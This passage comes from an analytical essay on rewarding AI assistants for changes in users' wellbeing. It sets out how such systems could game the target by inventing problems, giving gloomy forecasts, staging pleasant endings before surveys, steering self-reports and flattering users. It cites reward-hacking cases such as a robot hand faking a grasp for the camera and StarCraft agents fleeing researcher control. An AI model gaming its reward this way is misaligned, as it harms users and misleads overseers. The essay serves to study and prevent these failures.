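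A developer could fix this by rewarding the assistant for how people are doing some months after they stop using it. Some governments have tried paying drug services for results, but according to the review *Drug treatment service procurement*, this did not improve recovery. Clients waited longer for treatment, fewer completed it, and fewer completed it without coming back. However, more of them stayed abstinent or avoided injecting while they were in treatment. Paying services when clients don't come back also gives those services a reason to discourage former clients from returning when they need help again.

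### Inventing problems

A woman with a wellbeing score of 8 mentions that she slept badly on Tuesday. The assistant asks whether she might have a sleep disorder, and she worries about it and drops to 6. Over the next two weeks it teaches her breathing exercises and she returns to 8. If the measurement includes the drop, her net change is zero and the assistant gets no credit. But a company might well start measuring when a user enters its sleep programme, and report that people in the programme improve by two points. A feed could create the same pattern by showing videos about the warning signs of a failing relationship, followed by videos on how to save one.

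Nobody has caught an assistant doing this to real users to raise a score. In the closest example, the simulated user arrived pleased about her parking and ended up discussing childhood humiliations while her recorded progress increased. Agents playing games show the more general tendency to prefer a supply of easy problems to a hard one. In a competition to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, agents earned points for killing monsters on the way to a distant goal. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly.

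To prevent this, the developer has to measure change from the user's level before the system raised the subject. But that penalizes the system for raising real problems. If it asks about an odd-looking mole, the user may drop from 8 to 5 until a doctor has looked at it. Such a question will usually lower the score over a month, though over ten years one early diagnosis could outweigh a great many needless worries. So this fix works well only if the developer measures wellbeing over many years, which few companies could do.

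### Lower expectations and staged endings

Suppose a man has a 60% chance of getting a job, but an assistant tells him it is 20%. In the racing-car experiment by Blain and Rutledge, happiness depended on surprise about winning, which is 1 minus the expected chance after a win and minus the expected chance after a loss. If the same holds here, the gloomy forecast improves how he takes the news by the same amount in both cases:

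| Forecast | Surprise if he gets the job | Surprise if he doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (accurate) | +0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 20% (gloomy) | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

He also spends the week before the decision feeling hopeless. A system that adds up levels loses reward for that week, and the loss may outweigh the gain from his pleasant surprise. A system rewarded for the change from that week to the next gains from both his lower starting point and his better reaction. A trajectory target therefore creates a stronger incentive to lower people's expectations, although a level target would also favour this if people got used to expecting little and stopped minding.

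The evidence comes from small bets in laboratories, and people may discount a forecast from a machine that is always pessimistic. Even so, developers can easily prevent some of the problem by scoring the assistant's forecasts separately for accuracy, so that it loses reward for giving an applicant a 20% chance when similar applicants succeed 60% of the time. This doesn't work for a remark such as "most marriages are like this", which can lower someone's standards for life, because no later event will prove it wrong.

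A system can stage an ending so that it looks good when it is measured. In one experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clip looked closer to grasping an object. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to hold it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

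For an assistant, the survey at the end of the session is the equivalent of the camera angle. The assistant could save its warmest praise for the last few messages, and a feed could show its funniest clip when it predicted that someone was about to leave. The drug services' results may be a human example of the same problem, since abstinence rose during treatment, when staff could see it, but recovery afterwards was no better. It's also possible that people really were healthier during treatment and relapsed for reasons the services couldn't control.

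Asking users at a random time a day or a week later would make staging much harder. But fewer would answer, their answers would reflect more unrelated events, and some would dislike hearing from an app they had closed. A final-level target needs the same protection, while a sum of many levels needs it less because one staged moment adds little to the total.

### People with nothing to gain

The next table shows three hypothetical people over four weeks. The last column adds up the weekly differences between each person's level with the assistant and without it.

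| Person | Level at the start | Weeks without the assistant | Weeks with it | Own change | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student getting over flu | 3 | 4, 5, 6, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 6 | +3 | 0 |
| Contented retired man | 9 | 9, 8, 8, 8 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | +3 |
| Dying woman | 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | −3 | +4 |

Ranking these people by their own change puts them in exactly the wrong order. The assistant did nothing for the student, kept the retired man's life as good as it was, and gave the dying woman four easier weeks, perhaps by helping her ask for better pain relief or write to her son.

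While the assistant is talking to the dying woman, the reward still favors helping her, because ending at 2 scores better than ending at 1. The harm comes from decisions about where to put effort. A company that looked at the second-to-last column would advertise to students with flu and drop the features for hospice patients. It might also remove the weekly reminder to phone an old friend that kept the retired man at 9, because the scores of people who used it never rose.

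Addiction services in Maine faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when the state began to tie their contracts to performance. Shen (2003) compared Medicaid patients, whom the new contracts didn't cover, with outpatients whose treatment the state agency paid for. The share of clients with the most severe problems fell by 7% among the state-funded outpatients and rose by 2% among the Medicaid patients. Shen concludes that the contracts gave services an incentive to treat people whose results would look better.

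Other studies found no such effect. *Incentives in a public addiction treatment system* (2018) examined a later incentive contract and found that clients' problems grew more severe over time whether or not their service had the contract. *Drug treatment service procurement* also reports that financial incentives did not lead services to select clients. So the risk of selection depends on the details of the contract. It is also hard to predict which people a service will avoid, because severely ill clients have the most room to improve but may be the least likely to do so.

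Software could select people more thoroughly than a clinic can, because a ranking rule tests small differences in treatment across millions of people and nobody has to decide to turn anyone away.

The fix is to compare each person's path with the path of similar people who don't have the system. Slowing a decline then counts as a success, and so does keeping someone well. But someone has to predict the decline. Doctors are often wrong about how long a dying patient has, and mediocre care looks good if the prediction is too low. If a company's records led it to expect lonely old people to get steadily sadder, its assistant could meet the standard without doing anything about their loneliness.

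Bereavement is harder still, because a widow may not want to feel better quickly. If her wellbeing drops from 8 to 3, she has more room to improve than almost anyone, so a system rewarded for change has a strong incentive to concentrate on her. It could beat the usual recovery curve by distracting her whenever she mentioned her husband. Comparing her with other widows corrects for how fast people normally recover, but not for whether she wants to be hurried. The only narrow fix is to ask her what she wants the assistant to do.

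### Failures that a level target also has

Both targets reward flattery because it can leave a user happier at the end of the conversation than honesty would, as can agreeing to a double dose of painkillers.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes it clearer how much harm this can do. On average, the 11 models tested, including GPT-4o, endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. On questions from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases where the forum had decided the user was in the wrong. Newer models may flatter less.

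The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either flattered them or didn't. Those who had the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people imagined themselves in a written scenario, at 43% to 62% on the first measure and 21% to 28% on the second. Neither telling people that the reply came from an AI nor removing its warm tone made a significant difference.

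People still preferred the flattering replies, rating their quality 9% higher in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The experiments measured ratings, trust and intentions, but not mood, so they are more direct evidence that flattery would win under today's ratings than that it would win under a measure of wellbeing. They also measured intentions immediately afterwards, and some people may have apologised later.

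Measuring the user's wellbeing over a longer period helps here, because an unresolved quarrel with a sister will probably make the user unhappy next month. Targeting the change in wellbeing instead of its level doesn't help. Neither target counts the sister's wellbeing, though she may be the person most hurt. The flattering model's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Anderson and colleagues want developers to add separate limits on harm to others, which no measure of one user's wellbeing can replace.

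Systems could also steer what people report. An assistant might remark that most people in the user's position would call this an 8, or ask for a rating just after good news. A system with a level target gains by raising every answer, while one with a change target gains by raising the last answer and lowering the first, so both of those answers need protection. Independent measurement works under either target, except when the system has changed the standards by which a person judges, as with the conspiracy theorist's feed.

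Under a level target, a company that counted high scores as successes would look for people who are easy to keep happy, such as healthy, well-off users with plenty of friends. Most people's levels are stable for years, so these users are easy to find and would make almost any product look good. This problem is mostly limited to level targets. A change target would instead lead the company to look for people having a temporarily bad week, though a control group would expose either kind of selection.

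### What the general safeguards leave open

The simplest general safeguard is to count every fall in wellbeing fully against the system. In the table, four imaginary users all start at a true level of 5, but the app records the second user's level as 3. The last column uses independent measurements, taken at the start and a week after the end, instead of the app's own.

| What the system does | Recorded scores | A week later | Reward for rises only | Falls charged in full | Independent start and later finish |
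|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 5, then 6, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Records a low start | 3, then 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lets the user relapse | 5, then 3, 5, 3, 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Stages a good ending | 5, then 5, 5, 5, 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Penalizing falls in wellbeing stops the system from gaining by relapses and invented problems, provided that every fall is counted. With that penalty alone, a staged ending still scores higher than real help. Even the measure in the last column doesn't detect flattery or lower expectations if they still affect the user's answers a week later. It also gives a system no credit for helping the retired man or the dying woman.

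A floor forbids the system from choosing an action likely to take someone below, say, 4 when a safer one is available. This rules out the cruellest ways of creating a low start or a relapse. It doesn't stop a system from taking someone from 9 to 6 and back, or from using tricks that change only what people report. It can also block hardship that people choose. Anderson and colleagues give the example of an athlete whose training hurts and who feels proud and happy about it. Someone giving up alcohol may also need to spend a fortnight at 3. For people already below the floor, the rule has to be different, such as requiring the system not to make things worse. Otherwise every option for a dying person would break the rule, and the system's safest choice would be not to serve them.

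Control groups address more of these failures than any other single safeguard. They separate natural recovery from the system's effect, make it possible to credit the system for slowing a decline, and show whether contented users would have stayed contented without it. The company has to take the starting measurement before it assigns people to groups, or the system could still lower its users' first scores. A control group doesn't reveal whether flattery, lower standards or a staged ending raised the answers of people using the assistant. The comparison also produces an average, so a feed that slightly pleases most people and badly harms a few can look like a success.

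Dependence can also make a control group misleading. Suppose the company creates one by taking the assistant away from people who have used it for a year. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI at first made them more productive while their expertise gradually declined. Doctors in that position would do badly without the tool, which would make it look more helpful than it was. Denton and colleagues also warn that people who get used to an AI that rarely shows anger or disappointment may tolerate less friction from friends and family. Someone who had lost patience with their friends would miss the assistant more. The control group has to be people who never used an assistant, and they become fewer and less typical as more people use one.

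Letting users set the goal protects the people a standard measure serves worst. The widow can ask for company in the evenings and the dying woman for help with letters, and neither has to improve at anything. An assistant also gets less credit for solving a problem it invented if the user never asked for help with it. But goals can be manipulated, as baselines can. An assistant that gets credit when users reach their goals has a reason to suggest easy ones, just as primary schools had a reason to give low marks at age 7. Some people will also choose goals that hurt them, such as winning an argument with a sister who is right. And a depressed man may aim only to get out of bed because he no longer believes anything more is possible.

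These rules will not cover every way an AI could game the target. In further StarCraft experiments, the reward rose as hoped, but the agents had learned to run out of the area where the researchers' system controlled them, so the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Dharna and colleagues advise developers to distrust a new objective even after extensive testing. Anderson and colleagues want companies to repeat their wellbeing tests after every major model update.

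The last safeguard is to give no reward for the trajectory. The company trains the system on something else and uses a downward trend only as an alarm, much as therapists use a client's recovery curve. A system that gets no reward for a rise has no incentive to depress the starting score, ration help or stage a recovery. The drawbacks are false alarms and the need for someone to respond. The safeguard also doesn't fix flaws in the main objective, so an assistant trained on approval will go on flattering people.

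A mood score can also miss that flattery, because someone may feel better every day while an assistant encourages their delusion. Anderson and colleagues would therefore also watch for growing certainty based on weak evidence, and for reliance on the assistant in ordinary decisions.

The alarm is reliable only while no rewards or penalties depend on it. If managers earned bonuses for a low number of alarms, or if training penalised a model for triggering one, the company would again be rewarding change. Amanda Spielman, who chaired England's exam regulator, made a similar point about the marks given to 7-year-olds, saying that people find it hard to make a judgement without being influenced by what they know it is for. Separating the people who run the alarm from those who train the model would help, but it would also slow down correction of the model's mistakes. An alarm for decline will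 never go off for someone who has been at 3 for years, so the company also needs an alarm for low levels.
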